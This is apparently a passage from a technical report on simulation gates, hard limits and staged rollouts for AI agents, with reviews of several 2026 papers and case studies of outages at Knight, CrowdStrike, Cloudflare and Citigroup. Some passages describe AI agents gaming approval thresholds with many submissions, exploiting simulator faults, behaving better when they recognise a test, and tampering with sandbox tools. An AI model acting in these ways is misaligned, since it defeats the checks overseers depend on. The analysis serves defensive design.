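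These costs also suggest that the gate should stop any action with more than about a one in 2,000 chance of harm, because above that level the probability of harm times £1 million exceeds the £500 cost of a false alarm. By the rule of three, approving an action at that tolerance requires about 6,000 runs without harm.

A second, slower simulation could reduce the number of actions that people review. If it rechecked the roughly 509 stopped actions and, optimistically, caught 90% of the harmful ones and cleared 90% of the harmless ones, only about 58 a day would reach a reviewer. But it would also release about one of the nine harmful actions, nearly doubling the number missed. With the costs above, the company would save about £225,000 a day on false alarms but lose £900,000 a day through missed harm.

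### When an agent can try again

A harmful action is more likely to pass if the agent can submit several versions of it. If the agent submits 20 harmful variants, and each has an independent 5% chance of a false pass, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. This can happen even if the agent isn't trying to deceive anyone, because a gate that lets it revise and resubmit a refused sale, as in the first section, gives it the same repeated chances.

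Real variants are rarely independent. If a false pass comes from a simulator fault that affects all 20 variants equally, they pass or fail together, so the extra attempts add little to the agent's chance of getting one through. But an agent that learns from each verdict can adjust the next variant to exploit the fault, which could raise that chance well above 64%.

The gate can account for repeated attempts by counting them. To keep the total chance of a false pass at 5% over 20 attempts, each attempt can have only about a 0.25% chance of passing falsely. If the tolerated failure rate is one in 1,000, each attempt then needs about 6,000 clean runs instead of 3,000. The count has to cover all versions of the same plan, including those from other agents at the firm.

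Choosing the best-looking variant creates the same bias. Suppose ten versions of a sale would each cause a 2.5% fall, and the simulator's estimates vary around that figure with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. The lowest of the ten estimates will average about 1.9%, which passes a 2% limit. The gate can remove this bias by retesting the chosen version with new random runs, provided the agent can't switch to another version if it fails.

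### Backtest overfitting

Investment researchers call this problem backtest overfitting. A backtest replays past market data to measure how much a trading strategy would have earned. Overfitting happens when someone tries many strategies and picks one that fits chance patterns in that data.

The usual score is the Sharpe ratio, the average return above that of a risk-free investment divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, calculated the best score that luck alone would produce. For N independent strategies without any skill, tested on y years of data, the expected best annual Sharpe ratio is approximately

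[(1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))] / √y

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, γ is about 0.577 and e is about 2.718. With ten strategies and one year of data, the expected best score is 1.57, which would impress most investors. With five years of data, 45 strategies are enough to raise the expected best score to 1. With 1,000 strategies, it takes nearly 11 years of data to keep it down to 1.

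A common precaution is to hold back part of the data for a final test. In their paper on the probability of overfitting, Bailey and colleagues object that this test ignores how many strategies the researcher tried, and that researchers often already know what happened in the held-back years. They propose dividing the data into blocks, 16 for example, and splitting the blocks into two halves in every possible way. For each split, the researcher chooses the strategy that performs best on one half and ranks it against the others on the other half. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of splits in which the chosen strategy ranks below the median.

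Another correction, the deflated Sharpe ratio, compares a strategy's score with the best score expected from luck, given the number of trials. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), one strategy needed a daily Sharpe ratio of more than 0.26, or about 4 when annualized, because there had been 545 recorded trials and there were only 139 days of test data. None of the strategies came close to that.

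AI agents make the correction more important because they can run many trials before a person sees any result. In *What survives honest evaluation?*, Gençay (2026) built a system that records every strategy a language model tests. The corrected evaluation rejected every strategy the models discovered but approved simple benchmarks that buy and hold a broad set of investments.

A later study, *Can a search hold its own bar?* (Gençay, 2026), built the correction into the search. The score a strategy had to beat depended on the number of trials so far and how much their scores varied. In 36 of 37 searches with this rule, the system reported finding nothing it could certify. All 16 searches without the rule reported a strategy. None of the selected strategies, with or without the rule, had a return on new data clearly different from zero.

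If the approval threshold depends on an agent's own submissions, the agent could help a favourite strategy pass by submitting many mediocre ones. After 100 trials, one more strategy with an average score raises the part of the threshold that reflects the number of trials by about 0.1%, but lowers the part that reflects the variation in scores by 0.5%, so the threshold falls. Gençay tested two defences, a minimum value for the variation and a threshold that can never fall. Counting only independent trials would be fairer in principle, since 100 trials in these searches amounted to six to eight independent ones. But it would also make the threshold easier to lower, because near-copies would reduce the count.

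These corrections cannot repair a faulty simulation. In the earlier study, Gençay planted a strategy that used future prices. It had a Sharpe ratio of 35 and passed every test for overfitting because its simulated profits did not come from luck. The system prevented strategies from using future prices by giving the AI agents only tools that use past data.

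## Do AI agents do less damage when their actions are simulated first?

In *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026) broke a web application in five ways and let a language model repair it, with and without a simulation gate called GuardedAct. The repairs degraded 25.6% of the services that had been working when the repairs ran immediately, and 5.2% with GuardedAct. But simulation explains only part of that drop, and the gate's scoring formula has a flaw that could let dangerous repairs through.

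### How GuardedAct decides

GuardedAct starts with a diagnosis of the fault, a map of which services call which, and recent measurements of load, delay and errors. The language model proposes a ranked list of repairs. It can choose from only five types: restart a service, drain it, shift its traffic elsewhere, limit its requests, or restore a configuration's earlier version.

A digital twin then tries each repair. It consists of simple stand-ins for the services, which replay the last five minutes of measurements. The twin applies the repair and follows its effects from service to service for 60 simulated seconds. A service counts as degraded while its slowest 1% of requests take at least 50% longer than before, or while its error rate is more than five percentage points higher. GuardedAct adds up the damage to all services within three calls of the repaired one:

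blast radius B = sum of (traffic weight × share of the minute spent degraded)

The traffic weight is a service's request rate on a scale from 0 to 1. The gate then calculates a score:

score = 1 − (B / Bmax) × (1 − r)

Bmax is the largest blast radius among the repairs proposed for the same incident. The number r represents how easily operators can undo that type of repair, from 0.10 for a restart to 0.90 for a configuration rollback. If the score is at least 0.6, the gate carries out the repair; otherwise, it asks a person.

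Cai and colleagues ran 500 trials on DeathStarBench, a demonstration social network, with 100 for each fault. The faults were an overloaded processor, a slow service, a memory leak, a wrong setting and an unstable network connection.

| | Direct execution | Fixed rule for each fault | Five repair types, no simulation | GuardedAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working services degraded | 25.6% | 19.8% | 14.2% | 5.2% |
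| Trials that recovered within five minutes | 64.0% | 66.0% | 78.0% | 87.4% |
| Failed repairs successfully undone | 55% | 62% | 70% | 90% |
| Average time to recovery | 59.6 s | 60.0 s | 52.6 s | 61.4 s |
| Repairs sent to a person | 0% | 0% | 0% | 35% |

### How much of the gain comes from simulation?

More than half of GuardedAct's reduction in damage came from a hard limit that needs no simulation. Restricting the model to five types of repair cut the damage by 11.4 percentage points, and the rest of GuardedAct cut it by another 9 points.

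Human review may account for much of those 9 points. If people had reviewed a random 35% of the repairs and prevented all the damage from them, that alone would have lowered the damage from 14.2% to about 9.2%. The researchers tested GuardedAct with only the simulator removed, and recovery fell by up to 12 percentage points, but they do not report that version's damage. The results therefore cannot show how much of the 9 points came from simulation and how much from human review.

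Cai and colleagues also do not say what the reviewers did. The recovery times suggest the reviews took almost no time. GuardedAct was 8.8 seconds slower than the model that was only restricted to five repair types, and the simulation took 8.2 seconds per repair. If a person had spent just one minute each on 35% of the repairs, the average recovery time would have risen by 21 seconds. A company that uses real engineers should expect a longer delay.

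The researchers also varied the score that a repair needs in order to run without review:

| Required score | Harm rate | Trials that recovered | Repairs sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 12% | 94% | 5% |
| 0.55 | below 4% | 90% | 28% |
| 0.70 | below 4% | 82% | 50% |
| 0.90 | below 2% | 65% | 80% |

A strict gate prevents damage partly by leaving the application broken. At 0.90, about a third of the trials did not recover in time.

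The trade-off is generally plausible, but the exact figures are doubtful. At the default score of 0.6, the harm rate is below 4% here, but the main results show damage of 5.2%, and the paper does not explain the difference. A required score of 0.30 sent only 5% of repairs to people and gave the highest recovery, yet removing the gate in a separate test cut recovery by 14 to 20 points. Letting that last 5% of repairs run should not have made such a large difference.

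The experiment measured damage on the running application rather than in the twin, which is an important strength. But it covers only one application and five faults that the researchers chose. The twin replays recorded traffic, so it could miss lasting overloads caused by retries, and it simulates only sixty seconds, which is too short to show whether the application would recover.

### A dangerous repair can pass beside a worse one

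The score is flawed because it divides each blast radius by the worst one on the same list. Suppose the model proposes draining a service, and the twin predicts a blast radius of 2, equivalent to degrading two of the busiest services for the whole minute. Draining has an r of 0.20.

| Worst blast radius on the list | Score for draining | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (draining is the worst) | 1 − (2/2) × 0.8 = 0.20 | A person reviews it |
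| 5 (another repair is worse) | 1 − (2/5) × 0.8 = 0.68 | The gate carries it out |

The predicted damage is the same in both cases. A dangerous repair can therefore pass the gate just because the model happened to list a terrible alternative. The formula also causes false alarms. A restart that would hardly affect anything scores 0.10 if it is the only proposal.

A configuration rollback never needs review at the default setting, because its score cannot fall below 0.90. It would pass even if the twin predicted an outage of every service. A rollback is easy to undo, but it can still cause an outage while it is in effect.

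Comparing each blast radius with a fixed limit would solve both problems. GuardedAct already has the data for this. It compares each repair with 50 past incidents to label it low, medium or high risk, but its decision formula doesn't use the label.

### When predictions do not make agents safer

A gate can also use a language model to predict an action's consequences instead of calculating them. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that had no predictions, agents that could request one, and agents whose actions a gate blocked if the predicted outcome was bad. The agents worked on two sets of tasks, one in digital workflows and one in a simulated household.

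For the workflows, the safety score measures how well an agent kept to its limits on tools, data and the sharing of information. These are the results without a gate and with one:

| Model | Workflow safety (0–100) | Workflow completion (0–100) | Household tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
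| GLM-5.3 Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

The gate made all four models safer in the workflows, a better result than the paper's title suggests, but only one model improved in the household. With the gate, the models processed about six times as much text in the workflows and about three times as much in the household.

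Predictions were much less useful when they were optional. Their effect on workflow safety ranged from −3.4 to +2.6 points, and GPT-5.6 Terra never used the option in the household tasks. These results support keeping the check outside the agent's control.

To test whether the content of the predictions mattered, Zhao and colleagues then reversed the predictions given to Qwen3.5-27B. Its safety score rose to 90.1, but its completion score fell to 13.7. An agent that does almost nothing breaks few rules, so a company that judges a gate by safety alone could choose one that achieves it by blocking useful work. GuardedAct does better here, because recovery rose while damage fell.

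In another version, the gate ran each proposed action in an isolated copy of the environment instead of using a model to predict the result. The safety score was 84.7, about the same as with predictions, although running the action should be more accurate. Completion was 78.3. Each run showed the effect of only one action, and violations still occurred later in the task. For example, an agent might copy customer records to a shared folder, which breaks no rule, and publish the folder three steps later. A gate has to simulate the whole plan to catch this before the first step.

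When Zhao and colleagues asked seven models to forecast violations several steps ahead, many missed a larger share than when forecasting only the next step. Overall accuracy sometimes stayed high despite these misses, because most steps were harmless.

### Recovering from cyber-attacks in a digital twin

In *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning*, Gao, Li and Hammar (2026) built an agent that restores a computer network after an intrusion. The agent proposes several recovery actions, runs them in an emulated copy of the network and rejects those that fail there. On a network with five servers, it recovered fully in about 90% of runs across three attack scenarios. Four leading general-purpose models each recovered fully in less than 75% of runs. Two earlier recovery systems, one of which plans ahead without checking its actions in an emulated network,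 did so in 50% to 65%.

In a second study, Gao, Chen and Li (2026), in *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference*, used a network with about 33 components:

| Attacker | Recovery with the twin-checked agent | Recovery with the best general-purpose model | Planning time, twin-checked agent | Planning time, best general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
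| Novice | 90% | 72% | 80 min | 29 min |
| Experienced | 88% | 67% | 103 min | 74 min |
| Expert | 86% | 60% | 107 min | 80 min |

The chosen commands then took less than two and a half minutes to run, so planning took almost all of the time. The planner assumes that a safe machine stays safe during recovery. In a real incident, however, an attacker could use those 80 to 107 minutes to break into more machines, and the plan would then be out of date before any of it ran.

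The larger study also used the twin to check the model's diagnosis. The twin replayed the attack the model had diagnosed, and the researchers' system compared the effects with the real alerts. If they differed, the model revised its diagnosis once. This raised the share of attack steps the model identified from 50% to 60% for the novice attacker and from 76% to 87% for the experienced one. GuardedAct could use a similar check. Cai and colleagues warn that it may carry out a repair that looks safe in the simulator but targets the wrong service.

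Neither study shows that the agents would do less damage on a live network. Both judged success inside the digital twin, so the agent could practise in the environment that later graded it, and the results don't reflect any differences between the twin and a real network. Both also counted the networks that recovered but not the services that the recovery disrupted. The twin-checked agents were also specially trained on about 68,000 past incidents, unlike the general-purpose models. The results suggest that trial runs help an agent find commands that work.

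*SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a security system that addresses damage more directly. It first runs every containment command in a twin to avoid mistakes such as isolating the network's only working address directory (DNS) server. The system can take only reversible actions on its own, and it must prepare a script to undo each one. A person must approve wiping data or destroying a password, whatever the simulation predicts. In GuardedAct, by contrast, a good score can make up for an action being irreversible.

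### Order checks on AI traders

For trading, the closest comparison tested hard limits on orders rather than simulating them first. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) let two language models trade in a simulated market with and without checks on their orders. The checks limited the size of each order, the number of prices at which an agent could have orders waiting, and the total size of those waiting orders. They also rejected any order that would trade against another of the agent's own orders.

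In one task, the models had to buy a fixed amount, and neither broke a conduct rule. In the other, they acted as market makers. The only violations were trades in which an agent was both buyer and seller, which can make a market look busier than it is. These are the results for Claude Sonnet 5.5:

| Set-up | Sessions with such a trade | Average amount both bought and sold |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 10 of 30 | 22.9 lots |
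| No checks, with a reminder about conduct | 2 of 30 | 20.4 lots |
| Checks | 0 of 30 | 18.1 lots |
| Checks and the reminder | 0 of 30 | 18.7 lots |

The checks were certain to remove these self-trades, because one of the rules blocks them. They also reduced Sonnet's two-way trading by about 15%. Of 89 rejected orders, 63 broke the limit on the number of prices, while only 16 would have traded against the agent's own orders. A firm could probably have prevented the violations with the self-trading rule alone and lost less business.

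The smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, traded with itself in only 3 of 240 sessions without checks. The reminder reduced its two-way trading by 2.8 lots without a detectable benefit. The right controls therefore depend on the model, so a firm should repeat such a test when it changes models. A simulator is useful for this even if live orders are checked only against hard limits, because the firm can find out before release which limits harm its business unnecessarily.

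### Approvals that go out of date

A correct approval can become wrong before the action runs. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, measured how often this happens in five simulated systems, including a wireless sensor network and a program that assigns jobs to servers. Between 3.4% and 24.7% of actions that were acceptable when a checker approved them were no longer acceptable eight simulator steps later. In a system that acts four times a second, eight steps take two seconds, and GuardedAct's simulation takes about four times as long.

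A faster gate may not solve this, because in two of the systems the correct verdict had changed for almost half of all proposed actions after one step, and for only slightly more after eight.

Shraga and colleagues instead give each approval its own expiry time:

lifetime = distance to the limit / recent rate of change

Suppose the two remaining regions in the traffic example would run at 90% of capacity and the gate's limit is 96%. The approval lasts six minutes if the load has been changing by one percentage point a minute, and two minutes if it has been changing by three. An action that misses its deadline needs a new check or a safe alternative.

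With this rule, the share of approvals that had become invalid after eight steps fell to between 0% and 1.8%. In the sensor network, the rule did not reduce performance, while a single fixed deadline for all approvals did. But the rule relies on an average of recent changes, so a sudden jump in load can still invalidate an approval before it expires. Real checkers also make mistakes, but the experiment used one that was always right at the moment of approval.

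### Should the digital twin be mandatory?

An expiry time does not help if the twin was already out of date when it checked the action. Designers disagree about how much authority to give a model that can stop matching the live system.

Cruzes (2026), in *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure*, makes the twin a "mandatory safety check" for data centres and the networks between them. If a plan fails in the twin, the planning program must find another. The check is needed because the planner uses simplified equations that leave out effects such as brief power spikes and the time equipment takes to heat up. Cruzes's earlier tutorial on the same kind of system gives the example of moving computing work to a rack whose cooling cannot remove the extra heat, which forces the whole rack to slow down.

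*Agentic AI-RAN* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for mobile phone networks in which the twin is "architecturally optional". The system compares the twin's predictions with live measurements. If they differ too much, the agent relies on live data instead of the twin and makes smaller changes under tighter limits. It goes back to using the twin when the predictions and measurements agree again.

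He and colleagues tested this in a simulated network with 12 cells, the areas that phone antennas serve. Removing the twin had a moderate effect on average but a marked one in rare conditions, such as a sudden crowd of users. Traffic also changes quickly in those conditions and a twin is most likely to drift, so the agent may lose the twin when it would help most. The twin partly addresses this by working out responses to extreme situations in advance, but only those that somebody has thought of.

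The better choice depends on what happens if the action is delayed. The million-share sale can usually wait until the twin is accurate again, so a mandatory check does little harm. If the website agent waits, users in the failing region keep getting errors. Moving 5% of the traffic under a hard limit may be safer than doing nothing, if the agent can quickly move it back. Irreversible actions should wait in both cases.

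Both designs need a regular comparison between the twin and the live system, like the one Alibaba runs every day for its network simulator. Without it, a mandatory check can approve a change based on an outdated copy of the network, and an optional check has no signal for when to switch itself off.

### Agents that recognise a test

Some AI models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. How much this affects a simulation gate depends on whether the gate tests an action or the agent itself.

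When a gate checks the million-share sale, the simulator receives an order with a fixed size and schedule. The agent takes no part in the simulation, so it cannot behave better there than in the market. The gate only has to ensure that it releases exactly the order it simulated.

Approval before release is much more vulnerable to an agent that recognises the simulator, because the agent makes its own decisions during the test. If an agent does something harmful in one of every 1,000 live sessions, a test of 3,000 realistic runs would catch it about 95% of the time. But if the agent recognises the simulator in nine runs out of ten and behaves perfectly in those, it would do harm in only one test run in 10,000 and would pass the same test about 74% of the time.

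An agent might recognize a simulator from prices that never react to its orders, perfectly regular delays or customers with invented names. A tester can remove some of these clues by feeding the simulator recent live data. The tester can also let the agent work on the live data stream while the gate blocks all its actions. If the agent proposes much larger orders there than it did in the simulator, its earlier approval is weak evidence that it is safe. The agent could still notice that its orders never trade, so testers also need to compare its behavior in the first weeks of real work with its behavior in the simulator.

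### Keeping the agent inside the test

If an agent reaches systems outside its test environment, as AI agents did in 2026, the test can cause the harm it was meant to prevent.

*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes related problems on the computers where the Chinese company DeepSeek trains its agents. Some agents looked for answers outside the sources they were supposed to use, and some tried to tamper with the tools that ran their commands. One attempt damaged a file system and forced it to shut down. Other failures came from ordinary mistakes, such as when an agent that was only searching files triggered a bug that crashed the core of the operating system.

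The danger depends on the kind of simulator. A program that calculates how an order would move a price runs none of the agent's commands, so the agent has nothing to break out of. An emulation runs real software and may carry out whatever the agent types, so it must run on its own machines, with no outside connection and no passwords or keys that work on live systems. ByteDance's emulated routers sent false reports to the real network's monitoring system even though no AI agent was involved.

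The agent also must not be able to edit the gate's limits, measurements or verdicts. DeepSeek's experience shows that an agent can appear to succeed at a task when it has found the answer in an unintended way. The gate should therefore check the final result and also record the agent's steps in a log the agent cannot change.

Strict isolation makes a simulation less realistic. A copy of a shopping site that cannot contact the real payment company needs a stand-in for it, and each stand-in widens the reality gap and gives the agent another clue that it is in a test. One way to reduce these clues is to keep the agent out of the copy. The agent proposes an action from its normal environment, and the gate runs only that action in the sealed copy. If the action is a program the agent wrote, the copy still needs full isolation, because the program could try to reach systems outside the copy, just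 as the agent could.

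## Which failures got past pre-deployment checks, and why?

Knight Capital, Citigroup, Facebook, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare all had checks on changes or orders, but each still let through one that did severe damage, and Cloudflare did so more than once. Better simulation would clearly have stopped about half of the six failures described here. A hard limit or a staged rollout would probably have stopped all six or kept them small.

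As far as the companies' and regulators' reports show, no AI agent took any of the harmful actions, but a gate for AI agents would rely on the same kinds of tests, limits and warnings. The six cases show how checks fail but not how often, because companies rarely publish reports on mistakes their checks caught.

### The live system differed from the tested one

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, lost more than $460 million after 45 minutes of faulty trading. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), traces the loss to one of eight servers.

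Knight had written new code for its order router, the program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the code that counted how many shares had already traded. Power Peg would then no longer stop when an order was filled, but Knight did not retest it.

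Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time, starting on 27 July. A technician missed the eighth server, and nobody checked the work. On 1 August, seven servers handled customers' orders correctly, while the eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending orders. 212 customer orders led to four million trades in 154 stocks.

A simulation of the new code would have given a false pass, because the new code worked. An emulation could have found the fault only by copying the software from every live server, including the eighth. Comparing the software on the eight servers would have been much simpler. Installing the code in stages didn't help either. The stock exchange programme that needed the new code began on 1 August, so the earlier stages presumably never handled the orders that triggered the fault.

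Staff then made the failure worse by removing the new code from the seven working servers. Those servers still contained Power Peg, so they began to send unwanted orders too. A gate should simulate a rollback like any other change and be able to stop it, which GuardedAct cannot do at its default setting.

An automatically enforced limit would have kept Knight's loss small. The unexplained trades went into an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped new orders when the account exceeded it. Knight built up about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions in 45 minutes, an average of roughly $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop at $2 million would have triggered almost immediately.

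CrowdStrike, a security company, tested the same software that its customers ran, but with different data. On 19 July 2024 a faulty update crashed more than eight million Windows computers, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how the update passed several checks.

The update was a file of rules for recognising attacks. The definition for this type of rule listed 21 inputs, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20. This mismatch did no harm for months because the test rules and the first live rules had a wildcard for the 21st input. A wildcard accepts any value, so the software never looked for the missing input. One of the new rules on 19 July required a particular value for it. When the software looked for the 21st input, it read memory beyond the end of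 the list and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike had run 12 automated test cases and a stress test on this type of rule, all with the wildcard. More tests with the wildcard would also have passed. A separate program, the validator, checked each new file, but it also assumed that the software would supply 21 inputs. Emulation, in this case loading the actual file on one test computer, would almost certainly have caught the fault, because the crash came as soon as Windows reported the next relevant event. CrowdStrike now tests every new rule instead of stress-testing only one example of each type.

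### The check itself was faulty

On 4 October 2021, during routine maintenance, someone at Facebook issued a command to assess spare capacity on the backbone, the network that connects the company's data centres. The command instead disconnected all the data centres. Facebook had a tool that audits such commands, but a bug kept it from stopping this one (Facebook, 2021).

The company declined to give Communications of the ACM further details, so outsiders can't tell whether the tool simulated commands or checked them against a list of rules, or whether a more accurate simulation would have helped. The case does show that the gate itself needs testing. An operator can regularly submit known harmful commands, with execution switched off, and confirm that the gate refuses them. A hard limit in separate software, such as a ban on disconnecting more than a tenth of the backbone at once, would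 also protect against a bug in the gate.

Simulation could have helped Facebook recover. Its DNS (address directory) servers were set to withdraw from the internet if they lost contact with the data centres. This is sensible when one location has a bad connection, because users can reach another. When the whole backbone went down, every location withdrew at once. The loss of DNS also broke many of the tools engineers needed for the repair, and they had to travel to the data centres and get through physical security.

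Facebook ran drills in which it switched off a service, a data centre or a whole region, but it had never simulated the loss of the backbone. Doing so could have shown that all the DNS servers would withdraw together. The drills did help with the last part of the recovery. Power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return of traffic could have caused new failures. Engineers had practised bringing services back gradually, and there were no further system-wide failures.

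### A simulation that ran on live machines

Cloudflare, which delivers traffic for websites and filters out attacks, released a new filter rule on 2 July 2019 in what it called "simulate" mode. The rule checked real requests but blocked none of them. Cloudflare used this mode to measure how often a rule would block harmless requests or miss attacks.

The rule still had to run on live machines, and it used up their processing capacity worldwide. The outage lasted 27 minutes, and Cloudflare lost about 80% of its traffic (Graham-Cumming, 2019, *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019*).

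The fault was in a pattern that the rule used to search text. In simplified form, the pattern meant "anything, then anything, then an equals sign, then anything". A search program can divide the text before the equals sign between the first two parts in many ways, and it may try a large number of them. In Graham-Cumming's example, the text "x=x" takes 23 steps, and 20 x's after the equals sign take 555. His published figures fit the formula

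steps = n² + 7n + 15

where n is the number of x's after the equals sign. At that rate, 1,000 x's would take about a million steps.

Cloudflare had tested the rule on a huge collection of requests, some that the filter should block and some that it should allow, but the tests did not check processor use. Timing the tests would not have revealed the problem either, because the full set took no longer with the new rule than before. To find the fault in a simulation, a tester would have needed to measure processor time on text chosen to slow the pattern down. Models of line loading can similarly miss blackouts like the Iberian one because they leave out voltage.

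A hard limit on processor time would have been more dependable because it works for patterns that nobody has thought to test. Cloudflare had such a protection but had removed it by mistake a few weeks earlier while trying to reduce processor use. It restored the protection and planned to switch to search software with a guaranteed maximum running time.

An AI agent that works on live data while a gate blocks its actions poses the same danger. It can't place an order or move traffic, but it can still use up the processors, memory or database connections that the live system needs. It should run on separate machines or have strict limits on these resources.

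Test data can also end up in live trading. In October 2011, ten months before its large loss, Knight used test data in a weekend disaster-recovery exercise. One trading desk was still using that data to generate price quotes on Monday morning, which cost Knight nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that system, but the SEC criticised the firm for not considering whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

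### No check applied to the harmful part

On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the field for index units. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the order came to $444 billion, spread over 349 different stocks. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, describes how the order got past a long series of controls.

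The order system produced 711 warnings in a single pop-up window that showed 18 lines at a time. The trader could override most without reading them. The warning for baskets of shares worth more than $100 million was at the bottom of the list, and because a data feed was down, it showed only that the system could not find the basket's value.

The same missing data misled the trader, who checked the order's value in a field meant to multiply the number of units by the index price. Without a price, the field used −1 and showed −58 million, which looked close to the intended amount.

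The system's hard limits stopped $248 billion of the order, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024). But the limit for any one company's shares was $2 billion, and the order averaged only about $1.3 billion per company. No hard limit applied to the whole basket, although Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013. The trader clicked "OK" on a final confirmation box that correctly showed the remaining $196 billion.

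Later controls suspended many of the orders, and a program was set to spread the rest over the day. Staff who were supposed to monitor the trading did not alert the trader, who noticed the mistake and cancelled the order after 14 minutes. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares. An index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes, and the bank lost $48 million. The two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

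With the necessary data, even a crude simulation of market impact would have blocked this order. A gate that relied on the missing price could have failed in the same way as the warning. When data is missing, the gate should therefore refuse the order or escalate it, and never fill in a default value. An escalation should show the most serious problem first, so that the person who receives it doesn't have to search through hundreds of lines.

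The PRA also found that Citigroup tested its trading systems one at a time and did not follow an order through all of them. A test order a thousand times too large, sent from the entry screen to a simulated exchange, could have exposed the missing limit before a real order did.

Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025 began with a file that lists the traits a machine-learning model uses to recognise automated visitors. Cloudflare's systems rebuild this file every few minutes. In *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, Prince (2025) explains that a change to database permissions made the query that generates the file return duplicate rows. The file normally contains about 60 traits, but the duplicates pushed it past the limit of 200 in the software that reads it, and the software crashed.

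Cloudflare was changing the database gradually, but each new file went to the whole network. Every five minutes, the network received a good or bad file, depending on which part of the database had produced it. The network kept failing and recovering, which made engineers suspect an attack. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30 UTC, three hours after the first errors.

As with CrowdStrike, loading each new file on a test machine would very likely have caught the problem within seconds. Cloudflare's first planned fix was to check its own files as strictly as files from users. An agent's output needs similar checks, even when it comes from inside the company.

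This outage also shows that a hard limit can do harm if nobody has planned what happens when a system exceeds it. The limit of 200 existed to control memory use, but the software stopped working when a file went over it. The software should have rejected the file and kept using the previous one.

### Simulation, staged rollout or a hard limit?

The table gives a judgement on which controls would have stopped each failure or greatly reduced it.

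| Failure | Better simulation | Staged rollout | Hard limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight, 2012 | Only with a copy of the software on every live server | No, because the early stages did not include the triggering orders | Yes, on unexplained positions |
| Cloudflare, 2019 | Only with text chosen to slow the search | Yes | Yes, on processor time |
| Facebook, 2021 | Unknown | Probably, if the command could run on one region first | Yes, on the links that one command can disconnect |
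| Citigroup, 2022 | Yes, if missing data led to a refusal | Partly, since slow selling already limited the damage | Yes, on the whole basket |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Yes, with the real file and software | Yes | Yes, a rule against reading past the end of the list |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Yes, with the real file and software | Yes | No, because a limit triggered the crash |

More simulation helps most when it can test the exact file, order or command about to go live. It helps little when testers are wrong about what is running, as at Knight, or measure the wrong kind of harm, as at Cloudflare in 2019.

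Staged rollout can catch a failure even if nobody predicted its cause. Cloudflare's 2019 rule reached nearly every machine within seconds, but the first alert came three minutes after the release. In the November 2025 outage, an automated test detected the problem about three minutes after the first errors. If Cloudflare had first sent each change to 1% of its machines and waited ten minutes, it would probably have caught both failures with little damage. It would have had to monitor that 1% separately, because a failure there might hardly affect the totals for the whole network.

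A small stage can still miss failures that appear only at scale, such as the lease failure in the AWS outage of October 2025. Simulation is better at catching these, provided someone thinks to test the scenario.

Hard limits suit quantities with an easily defined safe maximum, such as the value of an order. They have to run separately from the simulation gate to serve as a backstop when it fails.

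### Security updates that skipped the slow checks

Cloudflare and CrowdStrike both had slower, safer release procedures for ordinary software than for rule updates. In 2019 Cloudflare tried new software first on its own employees' traffic, then on a few customers, and then on the whole network. Filter rules skipped these stages because the company wanted to respond quickly to new attacks. The rule that caused the outage was not urgent, but the procedure still allowed an immediate worldwide release. CrowdStrike likewise sent its attack-detection rules to customers without a staged rollout.

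After the 2019 outage, Cloudflare planned to roll out filter rules in stages, but other settings and data files could still reach the whole network within seconds. This caused another outage on 5 December 2025, less than three weeks after the faulty bot-detection file. At the time, Cloudflare was trying to protect customers from a serious flaw in React, a widely used web programming library (Cloudflare, 2025).

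Engineers released the main protective change in stages. They then noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle it. Switching the tool off looked harmless because it had no effect on customers' traffic, so they did it everywhere at once. This triggered a bug that had gone undetected for years. Requests for websites that accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic failed for roughly 25 minutes.

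Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) reports that the company now releases most internal configuration changes in stages, with monitoring and automatic rollback. If software cannot read a new file, it keeps using the last one that worked. Cloudflare says these measures would have prevented the November and December outages from spreading across the network.

The programme also caused an outage on 20 February. Cloudflare (2026) attributes it to new software that automated the removal of customers' internet addresses from its service. Staff had done this by hand, and the automation was meant to be safer. Installing a safety control changes a live system, so it needs the same checks as any other change.

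### The rush to patch flaws found by AI

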